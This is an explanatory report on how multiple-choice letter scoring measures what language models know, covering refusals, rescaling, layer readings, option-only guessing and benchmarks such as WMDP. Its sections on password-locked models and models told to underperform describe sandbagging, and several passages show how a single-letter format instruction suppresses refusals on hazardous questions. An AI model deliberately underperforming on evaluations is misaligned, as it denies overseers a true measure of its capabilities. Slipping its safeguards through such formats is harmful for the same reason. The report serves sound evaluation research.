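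Llama answered every open-ended question 10 times and Qwen 8 times, both at a temperature of 0.7. A program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot". By that count, Llama refused in about 10 percent of its replies and Qwen in 1.3 percent.

The researchers then sorted the questions by how often each model had refused them. They split Llama's questions into those it never refused, those it refused one to five times out of ten, and those it refused more often. Qwen refused so rarely that they only separated questions with at least one refusal from the rest. When the models saw the same questions with answer options, their accuracy was about equal across the groups. The correlation between refusals and correct answers was not statistically significant, and in several subject areas the models were at least as accurate on the most refused questions as on the never-refused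 ones.

This shows that the models can pick the right answer to many questions they usually decline. Safety tuning may still have reduced their knowledge, since the refused questions could have been easier to begin with, which would mask a loss. Comparing each model with its own base model on the same questions would test this directly.

Developers have a reason to preserve general knowledge during refusal training. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes a selection rule that favours refusal-trained versions of a model whose scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, hold steady or fall only slightly. A developer who follows such a rule will probably keep most of the model's general knowledge but could miss a loss confined to hazardous subjects.

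The same work trains models to refuse questions they cannot answer instead of guessing wrong. Such a refusal is a sign of ignorance, so evaluators can't assume that a model knows the answer whenever it refuses.

### How rescaling removes a refusal

In an invented example, a model reads a question with four options and then gives a probability of 0.90 to "I", the first word of a refusal.

| Next token | Probability | Probability after rescaling |
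|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.90 | excluded |
| A | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The four labels have an option mass of 0.10. To rescale them so that they add up to one, the evaluator divides each by that total:

*P*(ℓ | the answer is a label) = *P*(ℓ) / [*P*(A) + *P*(B) + *P*(C) + *P*(D)].

B's probability rises from 0.06 to 0.60 and B becomes the recorded answer, although the model would refuse nine times out of ten, and every time at temperature 0. Letter scoring can produce an answer this way even for a model that refuses every question in writing, as Llama-2-7b-Chat did on MMLU's "moral scenarios" questions.

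The softmax function explains why the ranking may survive safety tuning. The ratio between the probabilities of two labels depends only on their own logits:

*P*(B) / *P*(C) = exp(*z*_B − *z*_C).

The rescaled probabilities do not depend on the logit of "I", so they would not change if safety tuning only raised that logit. They would also stay the same if the training lowered the logits of all four labels equally. The ranking changes only when training changes the labels' logits by different amounts. In the example, B is three times as likely as C, which is a lead of ln 3, or about 1.10, in logits. C would therefore overtake B if training lowered B's logit by more than 1.10 relative to C's.

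Evaluators often assume that the ranking of the answer letters is sound. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which uses letter scoring for MMLU and for WMDP's cybersecurity questions, treats the letters' relative probabilities as meaningful for any model that follows instructions reasonably well, even if the model would have begun its reply with filler such as "The answer is". A model that begins with filler still goes on to name a letter, but a model that refuses does not, so the refusing model's letter probabilities describe a reply it would rarely give.

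A low option mass also makes the ranking fragile, and rescaling hides this. B gets the same 0.60 whether the four labels together hold 0.10 or 0.0001 of the probability. Suppose some of the refusals in the example began with the article "A" instead of "I", moving 0.06 of the probability to the token for label A. Label A would then have 0.07 and beat B, which has 0.06. If the option mass had been 0.90 with the same proportions, B would have had 0.54 and would still have ranked first after the same shift. Any rescaled score should therefore be reported with the option mass.

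The score excludes refusals only because the evaluator discards every token except the labels. If the evaluator instead recorded the most likely token in the whole vocabulary, the example would count as a refusal, even with the same question and four options.

### How the prompt stops a refusal from forming

Epifantsev and colleagues used this stricter method, counting a multiple-choice reply as a refusal whenever its most likely first token was anything other than A, B, C or D. They found almost no refusals, even on questions that Llama refused most of the time in open-ended form. Since they did not rescale, the multiple-choice prompt itself must have changed what the models were about to write.

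To find out which part of the prompt was responsible, they took 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form but answered correctly by letter. Every version of the prompt contained the question, the four options and the cue "Answer:". They tracked the probability of "I" as a proxy for refusal. In the open-ended runs, 99.5 percent of Llama's refusals began with "I", compared with 1.7 percent of its other replies.

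With only the question and options, the probability of "I" was about 0.5. Adding a sentence that introduced the task as a multiple-choice question left it between about 0.34 and 0.52. When the researchers added an instruction to reply with a single letter, the probability of "I" fell to about 0.05 and that of the correct letter rose to about 0.75. Three wordings of the instruction had this effect, and placing it in the system prompt or the user's message made no significant difference. The results for Qwen were similar.

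Listing the options therefore did not suppress refusal by itself. If an evaluator scores Llama without the format instruction, rescaling may produce the right letter even though the model would often have refused. With the instruction, the model would usually write that letter itself. Two evaluators could therefore report identical accuracy on WMDP but have quite different evidence about refusals.

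#### Readings from the layers

A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 36 in Qwen3-8B, and only the last one produces the actual prediction. Epifantsev and colleagues used a technique called the tuned lens to estimate what the model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. For each layer, the technique fits a linear map from that layer's activations to the final layer's. The mapped activations then give a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

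In the multiple-choice format, the probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen. The curves looked the same for refused and never-refused questions, and the refusal token stayed near zero throughout. In the open-ended format, the refusal token gained probability gradually, from about layer 11 to layer 25 in Llama and from layer 16 to layer 35 in Qwen. The models seem to select a letter before a refusal can build up. Some of the contrast could come from the researchers fitting a separate lens to each format, although the final predictions differ in the same direction.

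A second measurement doesn't depend on the lens. The researchers took a separate set of prompts and averaged a model's activations over those it refused and, separately, over those it answered. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in activation space associated with refusal. They then used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how closely the activations for each WMDP question pointed in that direction.

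At layer 11 in Llama, the questions it usually refused had a similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 in open-ended form and about 0.035 when they came with options and an instruction to answer with one letter. Harmless prompts had a similarity of about 0.03, and a reference set of harmful prompts had 0.34. By this measure, hazardous questions in the fixed-option format were therefore almost the same as harmless prompts. Qwen showed the same tendency weakly, and only 67 refused questions were available to measure it.

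#### Switching off the heads that choose the letter

In these readings, early commitment to a letter and the absence of refusal occur together. To test whether one causes the other, Epifantsev and colleagues ranked attention heads by how much each added directly to the logits of the four answer letters. They then disabled the top ten while the model read multiple-choice questions that it usually refused in open-ended form but answered correctly by letter.

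In Llama, disabling the heads that promote the answer letter lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 0.77 to between 0.64 and 0.65 and raised the probability of the refusal token from about 0.007 to about 0.05. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers changed almost nothing. These results show that the heads that promote the answer letter also help suppress refusal in this model.

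However, the effect is small. With the heads disabled, the correct letter was still more than ten times as likely as the refusal token. The refusal token's probability also remained far below the 0.5 that Llama gave it without the format instruction, so most of the suppression must work through something other than these ten heads. The causal result also held only for Llama. In Qwen, the letter was much harder to dislodge and the refusal did not return, nor did it return when the system prompt insisted on a single letter.

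Both models are small and all the results come from one benchmark, but other evidence suggests the behaviour is more widespread. Epifantsev and colleagues cite Chen and others (2026), who found that 14 models violated policies more often when a harmful request took the form of a multiple-choice question with no harmless option. They also cite Góral and others (2025), who gave models questions with only wrong options. Models trained for alignment tended to choose one anyway, while base models were more likely to decline. Training a model to be helpful may therefore be part of why it picks a letter.

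### Whether the ranking reflects knowledge

Getting an answer from a model that would refuse is useful only if the answer depends on what the model knows. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. For a question *q* and a scoring method *S*, they take every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer and calculate

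*K*(*q*; *S*) = (pairs in which *S* gives the correct answer the higher score) / (all pairs).

A question with one correct and three incorrect options has three pairs, each matching the correct option with an incorrect one. If a model ranks the correct option second, it wins two of the three comparisons and *K* is 0.67, while a random ranking averages 0.5. Accuracy gives no credit for second place, so a model that always ranked the correct option second would score zero percent, even though its rankings would contain plenty of information about the answer.

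The definition depends on the scoring method, so Gekhman and colleagues could check whether a model's probabilities capture everything it knows. They asked three open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 factual questions without answer options, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, had another language model mark them, and added the correct answer if it was missing.

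They then scored all the candidate answers in four ways. Three used the model's token probabilities: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of the word "True" when the model had to judge the answer. The fourth used a linear classifier they had trained to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer was correct.

The classifier measured more knowledge than any of the probability scores in all three models. The relative gap averaged 40 percent, with 14 percent for Llama and 57 percent for Gemma. In 9 percent of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

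Nobody had trained the models to conceal these ordinary facts, so the usual probability scores can miss knowledge even without safety tuning. Gekhman and colleagues did not compare option labels, though, so the gap for letter scoring may be larger or smaller. How much of the gap is practical knowledge is also debatable, because a classifier trained on about 2,000 labelled questions may pick up information that the model cannot use when it answers.

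Rankings can also overstate what a model knows, because a model can answer some questions from the options alone, without knowing the fact.

### When training changes the choice itself

Safety tuning that teaches refusal mostly adds a new kind of reply, but other training can teach a model to choose wrong answers. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do this to see whether evaluators could uncover an ability known to be there.

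A model can possess a capability without exhibiting it. It exhibits the capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate like a professional, but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. A capability that the model possesses but doesn't exhibit is hidden from an evaluator who doesn't know a prompt that works.

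A password-locked model gives good answers only when its prompt contains a password. To make one, the researchers trained a model to give strong answers to prompts with the password and to imitate a much weaker model on prompts without it. For MMLU, Mistral-7B learned to give the correct letter when the password was present and to copy the choices of a weaker Pythia model when it was absent.

#### Why fixed options offer no protection

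Suppose, in another invented example, that B is correct and that a locked model without its password gives A to D the probabilities 0.05, 0.20, 0.70 and 0.05. The option mass is already 1.00, so rescaling changes nothing and letter scoring picks C. The lock has changed the probabilities that letter scoring measures. The option mass doesn't reveal this, because the model appears to be answering normally.

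Greenblatt and colleagues graded the model's answer at temperature 0. When that answer is a single letter, it is the letter with the highest probability, so letter scoring would give the same result.

The researchers also tried to lock models by training them to spread their probability evenly over all tokens when the password was missing. This worked poorly because the model still chose the correct answer at temperature 0 if that answer kept even a slight advantage. With probabilities of 0.249, 0.253, 0.249 and 0.249 for options A to D, for instance, the model chooses B. A forced choice can therefore recover knowledge when training has made the options almost equally likely, but it fails when training has ranked a wrong option first.

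#### What recovered the locked answers

The researchers tried to recover the locked abilities without using the password. Besides MMLU, their main tasks were writing code, solving math problems and explaining errors in code.

| Method | What the evaluator needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good answers | High-quality worked answers | Recovered most of the performance, often after a single example on tasks with long answers and after a few hundred on MMLU |
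| Fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers | Answers that are often wrong | Better than the weaker model, but often far below the performance with the password |
| Expert iteration (the model is repeatedly fine-tuned on the best of its own answers) | A way to grade answers | Recovered most of the performance on code and error explanations if the locked model's answers were good enough to start from |
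| Iterated DPO (repeated training to prefer the better of two of its own answers) | A way to grade answers | Similar to expert iteration |
| Solved examples in the prompt | A few correct answers | Sometimes not enough on MMLU |

Fine-tuning on one subject often unlocked others too, although this varied by subject on MMLU. Methods that relied on grading did worse in mathematics because the locked model imitated a very weak one and so rarely produced a correct solution that training could reinforce.

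Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that unlocking performance on MMLU took more examples because a single letter carries less information than a long answer and is easier to memorise. This makes locked abilities harder to find with multiple-choice tests, because the scores are easy to lock and take more data to unlock.

Real hidden capabilities may be harder to recover than the strong behaviour in these models, because the researchers trained that behaviour in deliberately. In an experiment with tiny models, those locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked after training.

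#### Evidence from 2026

A prompt can also lower a forced-choice score without further training. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) instructed four open-weight models to underperform and gave them an incentive to do so. The researchers then tried several ways to recover the correct answers. The table shows some of their results on WMDP, where guessing gives 25 percent. "Started reply" means the researchers wrote the opening words of the answer, committing the model to state the correct option.

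| WMDP accuracy, percent | Told to underperform | Started reply | Five solved examples | Light fine-tuning | Retrained heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.8 | 28.3 | 19.9 | 54.1 | **60.7** |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.3 | 60.8 | **63.8** | 48.3 | 63.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 48.8 | 33.3 | 48.3 | 54.1 | **57.5** |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.5 | 17.0 | 22.4 | 57.9 | **62.9** |

Mistral scored like a model with no knowledge of the subjects, yet fine-tuning a small set of added parameters on a few correct examples more than doubled its accuracy. A few examples could hardly have taught it that much biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so most of the knowledge must already have been in the model. The last column shows results for Niyigaba and colleagues' own method. They looked for attention heads whose connections to related heads weakened when the model underperformed, and trained only a small adjustment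 to those heads.

Llama scored well below 25 percent, which suggests that it recognised many of the right answers and avoided them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform may instead settle on certain positions in the list, so evaluators can't rely on seeing such a low score.

For models with a trained-in lock, the same team's results differ from those of Greenblatt and colleagues. Five solved examples in the prompt brought two password-locked Mistral models to 57.8 and 51.4 percent accuracy. Light fine-tuning reached only 39.2 and 21.5 percent, and its results varied widely between runs. The number of examples may explain part of the difference, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed several hundred to unlock MMLU. When the locking training had also altered the models' internal representations, five solved examples produced only 26.8 and 28.1 percent.

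An evaluator who doesn't know how a model's ability was hidden therefore can't rely on any single method. Starting the model's reply for it doubled Qwen's accuracy but lowered GPT-OSS's by more than 15 points, below what it had scored when told to underperform.

### How far a high or a low score can be trusted

A high score is stronger evidence of knowledge than a low score is of ignorance, because ignorance rarely produces a high score but is only one of several causes of a low one. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack some knowledge. Suppose also that half of the models with the knowledge would score near chance, because they withhold it or cannot use the format, and that a model without it would score clearly above chance only once in 200 tests. A high score then raises the probability that the model has the knowledge from 50 to about 99 percent, while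 a score near chance lowers it only to about 33 percent.

The imbalance is real, although these figures are invented and the first is too optimistic for any benchmark whose options give away some answers. A low score is better evidence of ignorance if it stays low after the evaluator fine-tunes the model on several hundred correct answers, and if the model has shown on harmless questions that it can answer by letter.

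Neither result indicates how the model behaves with users, as shown by Llama-3.1-8B's answers to WMDP questions it usually refused. The problem also affects tests meant to measure safe behaviour directly. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models the same 220 items in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The items covered social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user's opinions), factual questions about AI, and general knowledge (MMLU).

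| Safe or correct answers, percent | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

The models looked more knowledgeable but less safe with fixed options than in free text. In the open-ended format, MMLU accuracy was about 9 points lower, while safety scores were about 5 to 20 points higher. The small difference for facts about AI is uninformative because that test had only 10 items.

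Part of these gaps may come from the grading. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones, and Gringras stresses that the differences reflect the whole testing procedure. Some of the MMLU gap came from three open-ended questions that still referred to the missing options. Excluding those questions reduced the advantage of multiple choice from 8.8 to 6.0 points when the models answered directly.

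Adding a fixed number of points can't correct for the format, because the size of the shift depends on the model. On the sycophancy items, GPT-5.2 gave independent answers 57.1 percent of the time in multiple-choice form and 60.0 percent in open-ended form. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 42.1 to 75.0 percent, which reversed the two models' ranking.

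## When the scored option misstates what the model knows

A letter score can be too low because the model would have written a better answer than its first token suggests, or too high because the list of options helped the model more than its knowledge did. Reducing one error can increase the other. For example, a model that reasons before it answers makes fewer calculation mistakes but has more opportunity to work backwards from the options.

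### Letters that differ from the written answer

The mismatch rate is the share of items on which letter scoring and the model's written answer pick different options. In *My Answer is C*, Wang and colleagues measured it for six open chat models: three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral. They used MMLU and 414 questions on public issues from OpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice prompts based on Pew Research Center surveys. They asked each question ten times with its options reshuffled.

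They also varied the instruction. The loosest version asked the model to select one option, a stricter one asked for only a single letter, and the strictest told it to start its answer with a single letter. A fourth version showed the expected format with a dummy question that ended in "Answer: C".

On OpinionQA, the mismatch rate fell with size in the Llama family, from 66.2 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model to 13.3 percent for the 70-billion-parameter model. Refusals explain much of the smallest model's rate, since it refused about half of the questions. But the scored letter and the written answer also disagreed on many questions that the models answered. Moving from the loosest to the strictest instruction lowered the mismatch rate for every model except one Mistral version.

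The dummy example backfired in five of the six models, producing more mismatches than the strictest instruction. With this example in the prompt, Llama-2-70b-Chat gave C the highest letter score about 85 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent under the strictest instruction. Its written answers varied much more. The dummy question had no content, so most of those letter scores reflected the prompt's last line rather than the model's evaluation of the options.

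The two methods can also be compared for accuracy on MMLU. *Look at the Text*, a follow-up by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), added Google's Gemma-7b. All the models in the table were told to give only a single letter.

| Model | Mismatch rate, percent | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy of letter scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7b | 56.8 | 50.8 | 30.2 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
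| Llama-2-13b-Chat | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Mistral-7B, version 0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Llama-2-70b-Chat | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral-7B, version 0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |

The follow-up reports 43.1 percent instead of 41.0 for Llama-2-7b-Chat's written answers. By either figure, letter scoring understated what the model could do. The shortfall was probably larger on the questions the model answered, because the written score counts the "moral scenarios" questions it refused as wrong.

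Comparing accuracies misses most of the disagreement between letter and text answers. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, the two differed on more than half of the items, but their accuracies were only about 6 points apart. Items where only the letter is correct offset items where only the text is correct, and items where both are wrong in different ways don't change the gap. Similar accuracies therefore don't prove that letter scoring records the answers a model would write.

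Gemma scored barely above chance by letter because it usually began by repeating "Answer:", so the evaluator read the probabilities two tokens too early. Llama 2 began with a space. Reading Gemma's third token and Llama 2's second made the letter scores slightly steadier, but they remained less steady than the text scores.

The follow-up tested how steady each model's answers were by adding typos, swapping letters or words, and reordering the options. It measured this with entropy, which is 0 bits if the answer never changes and 2 bits if the answers are spread evenly over four options. With typos, Gemma's entropy was 0.60 bits for letter scores and 0.40 for written answers. With reordered options, it was 0.87 and 0.56. The Mistral model, whose letters and text rarely disagreed, was about equally steady under both methods. For Gemma and Llama-2-7b-Chat, the letter scores were less accurate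 than the text even after correcting for each model's estimated preference for certain labels.

#### Newer models

These models are more than two years old, and their age partly explains the size of the gaps. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini. Four people read a total of 1,000 replies to questions from a corrected version of MMLU and recorded which option the model had chosen in each. The researchers used Cohen's kappa to compare these readings with the results of automatic methods. Kappa corrects agreement for chance and reaches 100 when two sets of readings are identical.

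| Agreement with human readers | No format instruction | Format instruction | Solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter scoring | 74.7 | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Matching text patterns | 90.7 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Language model that extracts the answer | 95.8 | 98.4 | 97.3 |

Letter scoring comes close to the written answer in these newer models when they are instructed to answer in a fixed format. Even without that instruction, average accuracy was 58.3 percent by letter and 59.7 percent by extracted text, a much smaller gap than Gemma's 20 points. Molfese and colleagues left out large models because of cost and only hypothesise that they would behave similarly.

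Extracting answers from the text of replies also introduces errors. The extraction model in the table, xFinder, often accepts replies that contradict themselves. Molfese and colleagues gave it 1,000 replies whose reasoning supported one option and whose last line named another, and it marked only 1.9 percent as invalid. When a reply didn't settle on an option, xFinder sometimes answered the question itself, which credits the tested model with xFinder's knowledge. Someone should check a sample of the extracted answers by hand.

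### When there is no text to read

Wang and colleagues advise evaluators to inspect the model's written answer. Evaluators often can't do this when they are testing for knowledge the model refuses to share, because the model writes only a refusal.

Their advice fits studies of propensity, such as how often a chat model declines medical questions. In studies of capability, a refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer, while the letter score is at least some evidence.

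A mismatch caused by a refusal is not an error in a test of knowledge. Only a written answer that contradicts the letter counts against the letter score, so evaluators should report the two kinds of mismatch separately. In this invented example, two models answer 1,000 questions and have the same mismatch rate.

| | Refused in writing | Wrote the scored option | Wrote another option | Mismatch rate | Disagreement on answered questions |
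|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 400 | 540 | 60 | 46 percent | 10 percent |
| Model Q | 0 | 540 | 460 | 46 percent | 46 percent |

When Model P answers a question, its letter scores usually match its written answer, so they are reasonable evidence of what it knows about the 400 questions it refused. This assumes that the scores are as reliable on refused questions as on answered ones, which is doubtful if P puts much less total probability on the option letters for the refused questions. Model Q's letter scores are poor evidence of what it knows.

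When a model refuses a question, the evaluator can sometimes change the prompt to get a written answer to compare with the letter score. Instructing Llama-3.1-8B to reply with a single letter largely suppressed its refusals. If a model still refuses, the evaluator can measure the disagreement between its written answers and letter scores on harmless questions of the same form and difficulty.

### Answers that need working out

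Letter scoring measures the model's answer before the model has written anything, so the model has to find the answer in a single pass through its layers. This is often enough to recall a fact, but it is less suitable for a question with several steps, such as what fraction of a substance remains after three half-lives. A model that writes out its work can produce one half, then a quarter, then an eighth, using each result to predict the next, whereas under letter scoring it has to complete all three steps in a single pass.

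Molfese and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In science and mathematics, their eight models averaged 42.9 percent accuracy by letter with a format instruction and 47.2 percent when they reasoned step by step in writing. In the humanities, the figures were 54.7 and 55.0 percent. The gain in science is somewhat uncertain because xFinder, which extracted the written answers, agreed less well with human readers on long replies.

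A larger model also lost accuracy when it answered immediately. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 400 questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. It answered 73.8 percent correctly when it replied with a letter and 80.5 percent when the prompt told it to reason first, a statistically significant difference. Amazon's Nova Pro scored 57.8 percent both ways, but this comparison is weak because it wrote about 260 tokens even when asked for only a letter. Ovcharov scored the letters the models wrote rather than the probabilities of the options. At temperature 0, the written letter should rarely differ from the most probable option for a model like Sonnet that replies with little more than a letter.

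Omitted reasoning therefore matters most on questions that require calculation or inference. A letter score near chance on such questions is weak evidence that a model couldn't solve them if allowed to reason first. The lack of reasoning is less likely to explain a low score on questions that test recall of facts.

### How a list of options raises the score

The simplest way for a model to benefit from a list of options is to eliminate wrong ones. A model that can rule out *m* wrong options out of *n* and guesses among the rest has an expected accuracy of 1/(*n* − *m*). Ruling out two of four gives 50 percent, even if the model has never encountered the right answer. Molfese and colleagues cite Wang and others (2025), who suggest that models may choose the least incorrect option instead of identifying the correct one.

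A model may also recognise an answer that it could not have produced. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) formalise this difference in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. A freely generated reply has to belong to the set of all correct answers, whereas multiple choice only requires the model to separate one correct answer from a few listed wrong ones. In an example they give, DeepSeek-V3 chose the right option but wrote a wrong answer when it saw only the question.

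Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge by how a model ranks answers, so a model that only recognizes the right answer still counts as knowing it. A score that reflects only recognition can be too high if it is used to claim that the model could tell a user the answer.

#### Reasoning with the options in view

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much 27 models gained from seeing the options on 15 benchmarks. Their measure allows for guessing. If a model's accuracy is *F* without options and *M* with *k* options, the excess is

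*E* = *M* − [*F* + (1 − *F*)/*k*].

A model that scores 60 percent without options should reach 70 percent with four options by guessing on the questions it missed. If it scores 90 percent, Raman and colleagues call the extra 20 points "exploitation."

Models with more than roughly 50 billion parameters generally scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they saw only the question, and reasoning models gained the most. Working out a slightly wrong number and then picking the nearest option explained only about 23 percent of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them.

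"Exploitation" is a harsh word for some of what this measures. A model that notices that its result is not listed and then finds its arithmetic mistake is using the options, but it still has to solve the problem. Part of the gap may also come from the automatic grading of free answers, which counted a number as wrong if the model gave too many significant figures and the extra digits were incorrect.

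Raman and colleagues found that multiple choice remained a good guide to free-text performance if models reasoned only before they saw the options. In that design, the model first reasons about the question alone, then sees the options and must answer with a single token. An evaluator can apply letter scoring at that point, which avoids both the performance lost by omitting reasoning and much of the help the options give.

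This design does not suit every case. A reasoning model will start reasoning again once it sees the options, unless the evaluator can switch this off. A model that refuses a bare question will also refuse in the first stage, so the design is least useful for finding the knowledge behind refusals, which is what safety evaluators most want to find. For refused questions, the evaluator can instead score the model twice, once without reasoning and once with reasoning over the visible options. The first score is more likely to be too low, and the second is more likely to be too high.

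#### Answering without the question

A score most clearly overstates what a model knows when the model answers correctly without seeing the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) showed models only the options and asked them to choose one. In 11 of 12 cases, the models were significantly more accurate than a baseline that always chose the most common correct label. Larger models tended to do better. Wrong options can differ in style from the right one, and a model may use that difference to choose.

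Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on questions not used in training. It scored 39 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent, and 41 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where guessing gives 10 percent. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options for MMLU-Pro, which may have made the right answers easier to spot.

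These figures describe the benchmarks more than the models people test on them. Before the training, the same Qwen model scored only 23 percent on MMLU-Pro without the questions. A model that can use a shortcut when it sees only the options may also ignore that shortcut when it sees the question. An options-only score of 40 percent therefore doesn't mean that 40 points of the ordinary score fail to reflect what the model knows.

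### A law exam with the questions hidden

Ovcharov's exam comes from Ukraine's judge-selection commission, which publishes its question bank with official answers. He extracted 11,990 questions with four options each. He first removed every question that Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer from the options alone, testing each one under eight random orders of the options and rejecting it if Haiku was right five or more times. That left 8,128 questions, on which Haiku scored 20.4 percent with the question hidden, below the 25 percent expected by chance.

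In August 2026, he gave a sample of 400 surviving questions to three other models, again showing only the options. A model that tends to choose D will appear to know the answer whenever D is correct, so he ran each question four times, putting the right answer in a different position each time.

Let *q*ⱼ be the share of the time a model chooses place *j*. If the model ignores the content of the options, its accuracy when the right answer is in place *j* is also *q*ⱼ. The four shares add up to 1, so the four accuracies average 25 percent, however strongly the model favors some places. Any average above 25 percent has to come from the content of the options.

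| Model | Sum of the four accuracies | Average without the question, percent | 95 percent interval | Accuracy with the question, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 1.085 | 27.1 | 23.9–30.4 | 57.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.427 | 35.7 | 32.5–38.9 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 2.009 | 50.2 | 46.1–54.2 | 95.7 |

GPT-5.6 answered half of the questions correctly without seeing them, even though Ovcharov had already removed those that Haiku could answer that way. Sonnet's accuracy ranged from 12.2 percent when the right answer was at A to 65.0 percent when it was at D, so a single fixed order of options could have made it look either very poor or better than GPT-5.6. Nova Pro's result is consistent with guessing.

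How models pick the right answer without seeing the question affects how to interpret the score. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and the right answer is to perform "minor everyday transactions". A wrong option replaces "minor" with "various", which is not legal language. A model has to know how the law is worded to reject that option. Some success without the question therefore reflects real knowledge of the subject, but not the knowledge the question was meant to test.

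The models could also have memorised the exam, which had been public since July 2024. Ovcharov found no evidence that this explained the results, though the one model he could use as a control was weaker than the models in question.

Telling Sonnet to reason step by step raised its accuracy from the options alone from 34.3 to 38.8 percent, which is not a significant change. Raman and colleagues, by contrast, found that every reasoning model beat every non-reasoning model at this task. They used different models and mostly general benchmarks, so the effect of reasoning may depend on the kind of clue the options contain.

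The form of the options seems to matter more. Ovcharov repeated the test on 1,655 questions from Swiss law exams whose options only refer to statements in the question, such as "i and iii", so an option's wording can't show whether it is true. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet both scored 22.8 percent, slightly below chance.

### WMDP without its guessable questions

The same problem affects WMDP. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data filtered to remove documents about dual-use biology. To check whether the filtering had kept the models ignorant, they needed a test that did not reward skill at guessing. WMDP's biology section was poorly suited to this because always choosing the longest option gives 46 percent accuracy.

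O'Brien and colleagues showed three larger models only the answer options for the benchmark's 1,273 questions. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.7 percent of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4 percent and OLMo 2 32B 50.1 percent. O'Brien and colleagues then removed the 405 questions that all three models got right, which left 868. The table shows how the removal changed the scores of a model trained on everything and one trained with the weaker of their two filters.

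| Accuracy, percent | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered training data | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Filtered training data | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

After correcting for guessing, the share of answers that the unfiltered model appears to know falls from 37 percent on the full benchmark to 24 percent. An evaluator who used the full benchmark would have overstated the model's knowledge by about half.

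That correction may go too far. Filtering biology documents out of the training data lowered accuracy by 16.5 points on the guessable questions and 9.3 points on the others. If the guessable questions had depended only on tricks such as choosing the longest option, losing those documents should have made little difference. The three large models probably relied at least partly on knowledge of the subject, as with the judges' exam, so the removed set includes some questions that were merely easy for a well-informed model.

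O'Brien and colleagues also used a version that does not show the options. They excluded 197 questions that make no sense without a list, then scored the wording of each option separately by its mean log-probability per token. On the remaining 1,076 questions, the models trained on filtered data scored at chance. These models' scores of about 34 percent on the 868 lettered questions may therefore come from clues that survived the removal, or length-normalised scoring may have missed some of what the models knew.

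Unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format does not explain the low scores. Further training on almost 99,000 documents in that format raised accuracy on the 868 questions by only about two points, both for the model trained on unfiltered data and for one trained on filtered data.

A stronger model may be able to guess answers that weaker models can't. Across all 8,128 judges' questions that remained after the removal, GPT-5.6 scored 51.5 percent when it saw only the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues used three models instead of one, but they removed a question only if all three guessed it. Evaluators of a more capable model should therefore run the options-only test on that model rather than rely on the published subset.

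### Removing the options altogether

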